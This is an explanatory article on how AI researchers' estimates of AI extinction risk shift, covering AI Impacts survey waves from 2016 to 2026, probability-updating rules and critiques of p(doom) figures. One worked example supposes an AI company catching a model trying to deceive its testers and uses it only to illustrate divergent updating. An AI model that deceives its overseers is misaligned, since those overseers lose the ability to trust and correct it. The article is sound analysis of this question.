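# How AI researchers' views on AI risk change, and what changes them

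## Risk estimates, timelines and the three positions: the terms explained

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, used to think that advanced AI was decades or even centuries away. He now thinks it may be only a few years away, as he said in a TED talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He has also compared the current course of AI development to Russian roulette.

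Several well-known AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have publicly changed their minds about how dangerous AI might become, while many of their colleagues think the worry is overblown. They disagree about whether AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. The research group AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and, according to its *FAQ*, repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within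 the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Bengio's remark is about timing. That is separate from how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, whether that estimate changed along with his timeline, and how much of his opinion he would have voiced ten years ago. Much of the confusion about researchers' changing views comes from treating these as the same thing.

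### The vocabulary

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. This includes a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything that matters, though some people use the term only for extinction.

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give for such an outcome. L'Express traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with spreading it. The notation makes the figure look more exact than it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that no standard method for calculating a p(doom) exists. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so each figure reflects one person's judgement about the pace of progress, the technical difficulties and the competence of governments. Asked about a 10% chance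 of extinction within a decade, Hinton called it "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Axios notes that a passenger would get off a plane if its maker quoted a 10% risk, but that inside an AI company the same number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Forecasts depend heavily on which level is meant. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would arrive by 2042. When the question was instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports both figures and adds that the surveyors cannot fully explain the 56-year gap between two events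 that sound nearly the same.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It comes into most risk estimates as a condition. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. That is a statement of conditional risk: the probability of catastrophe given that someone builds very capable AI, as distinct from the probability that anyone does. If only such AI could bring about the catastrophe, the two multiply:

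p(doom) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, given that someone builds it)

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that very capable AI ever arrives and a 50% chance of disaster if it does. Ben is certain that it will arrive and puts the chance of disaster at 10%. Both have a p(doom) of 10%. Then a new model convinces Ana that such AI will arrive. Her p(doom) rises to 50%, while Ben's stays at 10% because he was already certain. They have seen the same evidence, and neither has made a mistake. A change like Ana's, in response to new evidence or argument, is called an update. Whether very capable AI will arrive is a crux for Ana, meaning a question whose answer would change her view on the larger dispute.

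Survey answers don't always fit this formula. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, which told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes. In 2023, the mean for the "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 9%. About half of the same people also answered a direct question about extinction or disempowerment, without that assumption, and the mean was 16.2%. By the formula, the first mean should be higher, because it assumes that the machine intelligence will exist. The most likely explanation is that people give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes.

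### Three questions that sound alike

Here are three figures that a newspaper might print in one paragraph.

- Extinction by 2100: in a forecasting tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments, gave 0.38%.
- Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date attached: the median AI researcher gave AI Impacts 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024.
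- Extinction within ten years: Hubinger said more than 10%.

Anything that kills everyone within ten years also does so by 2100, and anything that kills everyone by 2100 also counts as extinction or disempowerment at some time. A consistent person's estimates can therefore only stay level or rise from the ten-year question to the undated one. The printed figures don't follow that order because different people gave them. A researcher who gives 10% for all time, disempowerment included, may well give a fraction of that for the next decade, so Hubinger's 10% and the median researcher's 10% don't necessarily show agreement.

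Even one person's estimates are hard to compare. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Hinton at about 50%, Axios puts his estimate for extinction at 10–20%, and in September 2026 he accepted 10% for extinction within a decade. Treating these figures as a trend would suggest that he has become less worried, which doesn't fit what he says in interviews.

News reports can also garble figures when they repeat them. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's timeline as "within the next decade" in its text but "this decade" in its summary, a difference of several years. L'Express attributes the 10% figure to Coxon.

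Small changes in wording can affect survey answers even when the surveyors control them. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Loss of control is only one way AI could do that, so the estimate should be no higher than for AI advances in general. But the median was 10%, against 5% for the broader question. The same paper cites evidence that lay people's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were far lower when people first saw example odds of other rare events.

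Estimates for more broadly defined events exceed this range. In May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave 62%. That threshold is roughly the scale of a bad industrial accident, so the forecast doesn't belong in a table of p(doom) figures.

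### The three positions

It helps to have names for regions of opinion, and three will do.

People who hold the dismissive position think the risk is negligible or not worth planning for, and where they give numbers, these are 1% or less. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is an example; *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his estimate as 0%. The moderately worried think the risk is serious but do not think catastrophe is more likely than not, so their estimates are above 1% and up to 50%. Doomers think catastrophe is more likely than not on the present course, which means an estimate above 50%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds this position. He told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he considers the death of everyone the most likely outcome.

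The cut-offs are a convenience. The middle band is so wide that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and likens the odds of extinction to a coin toss, shares it with someone at 2%. Many answers also lie at or near the lower cut-off. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the 25th percentile of answers in the December 2024 survey was exactly 1%. And an estimate for a narrow event can place someone only provisionally. Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade puts him above the dismissive cut-off, but his estimate for the whole century could be much higher.

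Others have divided the field differently. A forum post, *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, divides people into doomers, worriers and dismissers, a scheme its author calls very oversimplified. Its doomers think catastrophe is almost certain, which makes them a much smaller group than everyone who puts the risk above 50%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters: those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. These two clusters are compatible with three bands of probability, since people can share a view of the technology and still differ about the odds.

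Many people refuse the labels. "Doomer" is often an insult, and *some reasons to not say doomer* objects to it on other grounds. It argues that the word turns a belief based on current evidence into an identity, which is harder to revise. Some people refuse the numbers too. Yudkowsky will not give a percentage, although the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, conveys near-certainty. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, refuses from the opposite side. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and she does not think these estimates are.

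### Four things that "views have changed" can mean

Someone may really have changed their mind. This is the interesting case, and we can be sure of it only if we have the same person's answers to the same question at two different times.

When two surveys seem to show that researchers' concern has fallen, the difference may come from the questions asked. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked them to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risks. Yet in the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 51% of researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The two results need not conflict, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about disinformation.

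People may have said aloud what they already believed. The Center for AI Safety presented its 2023 statement as a remedy for the difficulty of voicing such concerns, so a long list of signatures partly reflects how much easier it became to speak. In a discussion of *existential risk from ai survey results*, one forum user recalled feeling uneasy about entering a true estimate of 65% in a survey, apparently an anonymous one, on questions where respected colleagues would probably say 10%. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and express fear in private. That is one man's report of other people's conversations, but if he is even partly right, public alarm could rise sharply without any change in belief.

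Finally, the pollster may have reached different people, which can change a group's average even if nobody has changed their mind. This is called a composition effect. Suppose a field's product researchers all put the risk at 4%, its safety researchers all put it at 30%, and none of them ever change their estimates.

| Survey | Product researchers | Safety researchers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
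| Year 1 | 90 at 4% | 10 at 30% | 6.6% | 4% |
| Year 2 | 70 at 4% | 30 at 30% | 11.8% | 4% |

The mean has nearly doubled. The median is unchanged here, which is one reason to prefer it, but it can also mislead, because it jumps from 4% to 30% once safety researchers make up more than half of the sample. A change in who replies can also hide a real change in views. If everyone's estimate rises by two points, to 6% for product researchers and 32% for safety researchers, but 98 product researchers and only two safety researchers reply, the mean is 6.5%, slightly lower than in year 1.

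Survey results can depend on who is sampled and who replies. AI Impacts drew its 2022 sample from two machine-learning conferences and its 2023 sample from six publication venues. To check whether this affected the results, Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences, and found opinions very similar to those of the full sample. About 10% of those invited replied to the December 2024 wave. The survey team thinks it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that supplied the addresses. Analysing a subset of the replies can't correct for that.

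### What each kind of evidence can show

A repeated survey covers many researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists as a strength that asking similar questions at different times can show how experts respond to real events, and lists sensitivity to framing as one of the weaknesses. Because each wave reaches a fresh set of people, a survey can show that the average view has changed, but not that any particular person's has.

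A panel survey returns to the same people, so it can show when individuals change their answers, and possibly their minds. However, panels are smaller, members drop out, and people who agree to years of forecasting may differ from those who decline. A Delphi study is similar, but experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes one that MIT researchers ran in late 2025 with 272 experts and three rounds. A Delphi study can show how answers change in response to peers' arguments, but over a much shorter period than it takes for views across a field to change.

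Finding out what caused a change in views requires an experiment that randomly assigns who reads an argument. These experiments are usually less realistic, since they take place in one sitting with volunteers, often with no AI researchers among them. Before-and-after studies without random assignment provide weaker evidence of cause and have the same problem with volunteers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee at a Harvard event on existential risk put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at around 50% before anyone had spoken. That is ten times the median among AI researchers on nearly the same question in 2023. Such an audience can still be persuaded, but its starting views differ from those of most researchers.

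Memoirs and interviews are the only source that gives reasons in a person's own words, but they are also the easiest to over-interpret. People reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and those who never changed their minds seldom write about it. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade concedes it found the interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety staff are over-represented.

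A poll that is open when an event happens comes closest to catching people's reactions as they occur. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That was already above the median earlier respondent's forecast for the end of 2025, and later respondents gave much higher forecasts, according to *how 2025 ai forecasts fared so far*. The jump is hard to explain without o3. Still, the people who answered in January were different from those who answered in early December, and they were forecasting a test score, so the FrontierMath question can't show whether anyone's p(doom) also changed.

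## How far a consistent person should move when new evidence arrives

Whether the announcement of o3 should have raised someone's p(doom) depends on what they had expected. People who were already sure that such a model was coming learned little from its arrival, while those who had bet against it learned a lot.

The rules of probability limit how a person's p(doom) can change, though they don't settle what it should be. A consistent person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks next year's evidence has a 50% chance of moving her to 30% and a 50% chance of moving her to 10%, she should be at 20% now. Any other figure means she is ignoring something she already believes about next year.

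A consistent person can still predict which way her views will probably move, though people often assume she can't. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become one point more confident. There is also a 1% chance that she will drop to zero, and the two possibilities average out to 99%.

### Worry that someone can see coming

Joe Carlsmith, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to AI in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that people who hadn't been worried about AI became much more worried after trying a new model like GPT-4. That is reasonable if the model surprised them. But many people expected AI to keep improving, and if they also expected the improved systems to scare them, they should have been more worried already.

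His main example is GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability now should be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Carlsmith suspects that people in this position would often put the probability of catastrophe at something like 10%. If they split the question in two, they might guess 20% if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart and 10% if it doesn't, which gives 18% overall. Then GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, and they find themselves at 50%. In principle, someone could make money from this inconsistency, though it would be difficult to collect on a bet about the end of the world. Before the release, one of these people agrees to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. The ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe.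 She expects it to be worth $20 in that case, so she likes the deal. Once she has seen the model, she thinks the ticket is worth $50, but she still has to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith puts the mistake down to gut feeling, which lags behind argument because it needs something concrete to react to. He first heard about AI risk in 2013 and came to take the argument seriously, but it didn't feel real. He pictured charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, but AI made him think of "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. He compares this to young men who go off to war. Many would have agreed beforehand that the trenches would be horrible and that friends would die, but they only took it in when they got there. People who consult their gut when asked for a p(doom) will give too low a number for a danger they firmly believe in but can't picture.

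Carlsmith noticed the same thing with a different subject. In April 2023, researchers published a paper about 25 AI agents who held a Valentine's Day party in a small simulated world, and he felt himself becoming more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to seeing something like this, and a friend had told him it was coming. He learned little that was new from the paper, but it made what he already expected more vivid.

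His own published estimate had a similar problem. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that someone would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives a conditional risk of just under 8%. So he was predicting that if he saw machines that outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that things would be fine. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

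All this assumes that the later, more frightened self is the better judge. Carlsmith's counterexample is people with a flying phobia, who know that their estimate of a crash will shoot up once they board but shouldn't raise it now. He trusts his future self about AI because that person will have seen more, so if he meets very advanced AI and finds it less scary than he expected, he will conclude that he was too scared before. He calls trusting his future self a judgement call, and a sceptic can accept all of the arithmetic and still keep her estimate low because she expects a slick demonstration to impress her more than it should.

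### Which half of the estimate moved

The two factors in p(doom) are the chance that someone builds very capable AI and the risk if they do. Suppose a researcher puts the first at 20% and the second at 10%. After several years of fast progress, she raises the first to 90%.

Before: 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

After: 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%

Capability news alone has more than quadrupled her p(doom), but can never raise it above 10%, because the first factor can't exceed 100%.

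Real news tends to affect both factors. Faster progress leaves less time for alignment research, which might raise the conditional risk, while years of working with well-behaved models might lower it. If the same researcher raises the first factor to 90% but lowers the second to 2%, her p(doom) is 1.8%, slightly lower than before. A survey that recorded only her p(doom) would show almost no change. For the same reason, the shorter timelines in recent surveys don't show by themselves that p(doom) has risen.

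The split also explains how someone can consistently expect to become more worried. Carlsmith got the example from Katja Grace, lead author of the AI Impacts survey paper. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign after one mile. Otherwise, there will be no sign, and your risk will rise to 10%. So you can be 80% sure that you will soon be more worried, even though you think you will probably survive.

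A person may think that very capable AI is likely, that it will probably go well, and that nobody will get good evidence about the danger until late. She should expect her worry to grow for a while and then fade. But if the absence of an expected sign only justifies going from 8% to 10%, a jump to 50% needs some other explanation. Where the evidence isn't delayed in this way, Carlsmith thinks sceptics should usually expect to become more sceptical, since they think the evidence will prove them right. A sceptic who keeps getting more worried should treat that as a warning sign.

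### The limit on large changes

Suppose someone's p(doom) is 5%. If she is consistent, the chance that it ever reaches 50% is at most 10%. To see why, imagine that she writes down her estimate the first time it reaches 50% or, if that never happens, wherever it ends up. The average of the figures she might write down has to be 5%. If she had a 20% chance of reaching 50%, those cases alone would contribute 0.2 × 50% = 10% to the average. That is already too much, and no estimate can be below zero to bring it back down. The most that the average allows is:

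0.05 / 0.5 = 10%

More generally, the chance that a probability will ever grow to x times its present size is at most 1/x. A rise that is more likely than not must therefore be less than a doubling.

This rule is strict for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith applies it to the sceptic David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever raising it to 1%. (Thorstad has since called his figure too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk is a sensible method.) The rule applies equally to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should see at most a 1% chance of ever coming down to 99%.

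This also applies to people who are waiting for a more prestigious source to make the case for worry. Suppose a researcher puts the risk below one in a thousand, but says she would go above 1% if a journal like *Nature* published that case. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper, that possibility alone contributes more than 0.1 × 1%, or one in a thousand, so her current estimate is too low.

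Now suppose that 1,000 researchers all move from 5% to 50% over ten years. Each had at most a 10% chance of getting there, but that limits the share of possible futures in which a researcher makes the move, not the share of researchers who make it in any one future. The researchers read the same papers and use the same models, so in the one future in ten where the evidence turns out to be alarming, it can alarm all of them, and in the other nine it alarms none. A unanimous jump would be practically impossible if each had seen separate, unrelated evidence, but since they all saw the same events, it is closer to one surprise than to a thousand.

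There is some evidence that AI researchers were surprised by recent progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Anyone who made that mistake has a good reason to raise the first factor in their p(doom). Researchers who thought progress was on trend don't have this reason. Repeated surprises in the same direction also become harder to explain by chance. If a consistent person starts at 5%, the chance that their estimate will double four times, to 80%, is at most one in sixteen.

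A consistent person should still correct a bad estimate. Carlsmith says that if you were at 0.1% last year and 10% now seems right, you should say "oops" and move to 10%. He applies this to his own 5% estimate, which he thinks may simply have been wrong. So when a researcher's p(doom) jumps, we can't tell from the size of the jump whether she saw surprising evidence or corrected an estimate that never made sense.

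### How one event can push two people apart

How much a particular event should move someone depends on a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the event if a catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability if one isn't. To update, she multiplies her odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Carla and Dan both have a p(doom) of 10%. An AI company then reports that its testers caught one of its models trying to deceive them. Carla thinks deception is a sign that alignment is failing, so she would expect such a report mainly in a world heading for catastrophe, and she should raise her estimate. Dan thinks that in such a world the model would probably have got away with it, so he should lower his estimate because the company caught the deception and published it.

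| | p(doom) before | Chance of the report if catastrophe is coming | Chance of the report if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | p(doom) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 10% | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Dan | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 5% |

Carla and Dan agreed before the report, but Carla's estimate is now about five times Dan's. Neither made an arithmetic error. They disagree about what a caught deception implies about the ones nobody catches, and more reports of the same kind would only widen the gap between their estimates.

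People who agree completely about what an event means can still end up further apart in percentage points. With a likelihood ratio of 3 again, someone at 1% moves to about 3% and someone at 50% moves to 75%. The gap between them grows from 49 points to 72.

How far a person should move also depends on what they expected beforehand. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines two people who agree that they would be more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. One puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of the attack at 1%. The other puts the risk at 10% and the chance of the attack at 80%. After the attack, in her example, the first person's estimate rises to one in a thousand and the second's only to 10.2%, because he already thought the attack was likely.

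The point is right, but the first person's numbers break the averaging rule. An event with a probability of 1% can multiply an estimate by at most 100, so it could raise one in a million only to one in 10,000. If the attack would raise this person's estimate to one in a thousand, the starting estimate should have been at least one in 100,000. Even someone who works at a forecasting site, as Hickman does at Metaculus, can make this mistake.

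### Testing whether people change their minds too much

Real people don't calculate likelihood ratios, and their errors seem to follow a pattern. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial market data, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI researchers are similar, they may overreact to each new demonstration and underreact to the rare result that should change their minds.

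To check directly whether someone has changed her mind by the right amount, we would need to know how strong each piece of evidence about AI risk is, and people disagree about that. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, avoid this problem by starting from the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting more certain. If her estimate goes back and forth between 20% and 60% for years, she probably isn't learning much.

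Movement over a period is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the person's current probability. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent person, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

Their simplest example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. Half the time the first toss is tails and she drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. The other half of the time she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Her average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

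The proof takes one line of algebra. If a person moves from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

While she is still at p, the first bracket on the right is fixed. By the averaging rule, the average of q is p, so the second bracket averages zero, and so does the whole expression. The equation also shows that the test can detect a tendency to drift towards 50%. For someone who starts below 50%, every rise counts as excess movement.

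In the working version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) ran the test on more than 3,000 forecasters who had given probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so the tendency looks like a personal trait.

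The test is especially useful for p(doom) because nobody has to wait to see whether the catastrophe happens. But the data would be hard to get, because a panel would have to give probabilities for the same event repeatedly. The event would need a fixed end date such as 2100, because "within ten years" means something different every year. Augenblick and Rabin's test also requires independent sets of forecasts and, as a rule of thumb, a total movement of at least 3. A change from 5% to 10% contributes only 0.0025, so it would take 1,200 such changes. We couldn't get them by asking 1,200 researchers about one model release, since they would all be reacting to the same thing. It would be more practical to follow researchers' forecasts on many unrelated questions and see whether those forecasts generally move too much.

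In extreme cases, one person's changes of mind are enough to suggest inconsistency. Augenblick and Rabin show that a consistent person who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of her squared changes in probability) above 1.64. Each swing between 10% and 40% adds 0.09, so nineteen swings would exceed that limit. Such swings are plausible. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems suspiciously specific. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about.

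The test is hard to apply to timelines. Suppose a researcher's expected date for some level of AI goes from 2060 to 2040 and then to 2030. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any such sequence could be normal for some consistent person, so to judge hers we would also need to know how wide a range of dates she considered possible. Asking for the probability that AI reaches that level by a fixed year avoids the problem.

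### The objection that the numbers have no basis

Someone can pass all these tests and still be badly wrong, because the tests only check whether a person's numbers fit together. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person who updates properly from a mistaken picture of the world won't fail their test.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor argue that p(doom) estimates have neither past cases nor an adequate theory behind them. Insurers can count past car accidents, but forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. Unsurprisingly, the estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor republished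 the essay in autumn 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They also argue that little evidence could change a forecaster's mind, so people mostly keep their initial views. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to converge, which fits this argument.

A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate tiny risks ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores which one is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. This is a strong argument against trusting anyone's choice between 1% and one in a million, but a weaker one for the choice between 5% and 50%, because a forecaster who confuses those on everyday questions will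 soon have noticeably worse scores. Even then, skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to AI at all.

In her reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman argues that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say, for example, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. She also thinks that changes in a forecast are informative. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, news articles contradicted one another about whether it would happen, while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. She adds that we can see who keeps being wrong about AI in the short run and trust them less about the long run.

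The Ukraine example is less helpful than it looks, because forecasters could watch troop movements and had an answer within months. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters of extinction have no such evidence or feedback. They object to governments restricting AI based on numbers that nobody can justify. They have no objection in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and they favour forecasting AI milestones. Hickman's better argument is that giving a number opens a person to criticism. Carlsmith, for example, could find the mistake in his 5% only because he had also written down 65%.

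One way to narrow the gap is to forecast smaller disasters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that setting a deadline and waiting, the usual way to check a forecast, doesn't work well for human extinction. We can observe smaller losses of money or life, and we may learn something about the larger risks from them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which AI models estimate the chances of such events. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected, which is close to the question of how much capability news should move a person's p(doom). According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Institute tested AI models on conditional forecasts like these about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary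 ones.

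## Repeated surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2026

AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running record of what AI researchers expect. Katja Grace has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The survey can't track individual researchers' views over time, but AI Impacts has kept almost all of the questions the same, so the survey is the best evidence on whether the field's average view has changed.

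Over those eight years, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years earlier. Their median estimate of the risk stayed at 5% through 2023, then reached 10% in December 2024. Most of that doubling comes from how people round their answers rather than from a sudden rise in concern.

### How the survey works

AI Impacts tries to contact everyone who has recently published at certain leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 it used the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 it added the machine-learning conference ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR, bringing the list to around 20,000 people. The invitation describes the subject only as "the future of AI progress". People who don't reply get several reminders, and participants get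 about $50.

Even so, the response rate has fallen. It was about 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024.

Each respondent sees only part of the AI Impacts questionnaire. Most questions go to a random 5–50% of respondents, so that AI Impacts can ask more questions and compare different wordings of the same one. For timelines, some respondents get a list of years and give a probability for each, while others get probabilities and give the years. AI Impacts then merges the answers into "a complicated aggregate forecast" (Grace, 2022, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*) and reports the year in which it reaches 50%. Respondents have to assume that nothing major disrupts scientific progress.

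In 2023, each respondent estimated the chance of a terrible outcome twice. They first answered the five-outcome question, which assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists. At the end of the survey, they answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". About half got the general version, which covered future AI advances and set no date. A quarter got a version limited to outcomes caused by human inability to control AI, and another quarter got one limited to the next 100 years.

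### The four waves

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake because the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The December 2024 figures in the table come from Portfolio, which gives a median risk estimate only for the general question.

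| Wave | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median: extremely bad outcome, assuming such AI exists | Median: extinction or disempowerment, general question | Median: same, from loss of control | Median: same, within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | not in survey | not in survey | not in survey |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% | 5% | 10% | not in survey |
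| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | – | 10% | – | – |

Only figures in the same column are comparable. For example, the 5% from 2016 comes from a question that assumes very capable AI exists, while the 10% from December 2024 comes from one that doesn't. The general question has three data points, starting in 2022, and the five-outcome question has three, ending in 2023.

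### Did the median really double?

The mean answer to the general question rose from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in December 2024. If every respondent had doubled their estimate, it would have risen to around 30%.

A median can double while hardly anyone changes their answer, because people choose round numbers. Suppose 52 researchers answer 5% and 48 answer 10%. The median is 5% and the mean is 7.4%. If three switch from 5% to 10%, the median rises to 10%, but the mean rises only to 7.55%.

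The real answers were nearly as finely balanced. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts pooled the three versions of the extinction question in December 2024, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. Allowing for rounding, that is 752 to 766 people, and a median of 10% needs only 745. So the pooled median would have been lower than 10% if eight to 22 of them, depending on the exact count, had said 5% instead.

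A year earlier, in 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was between 38% and 51%, depending on which of the four risk questions they answered. It could have exceeded half only on the loss-of-control question, which had a median of 10% and was put to about a quarter of respondents. The share for the three extinction questions together must therefore have been between about 41% and 50%. It then rose to 51%, an increase of between one and ten points. Ten points would be a real change in the field's opinion, but one point could easily be noise.

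The 2.1-point difference in the mean between the two waves doesn't show whether views changed either, because chance alone could produce a difference of about 2.2 points. This estimate assumes that the answers have a standard deviation of about 25 points, which roughly fits the published shares, and that half of the 1,489 people got the general question, as in 2023.

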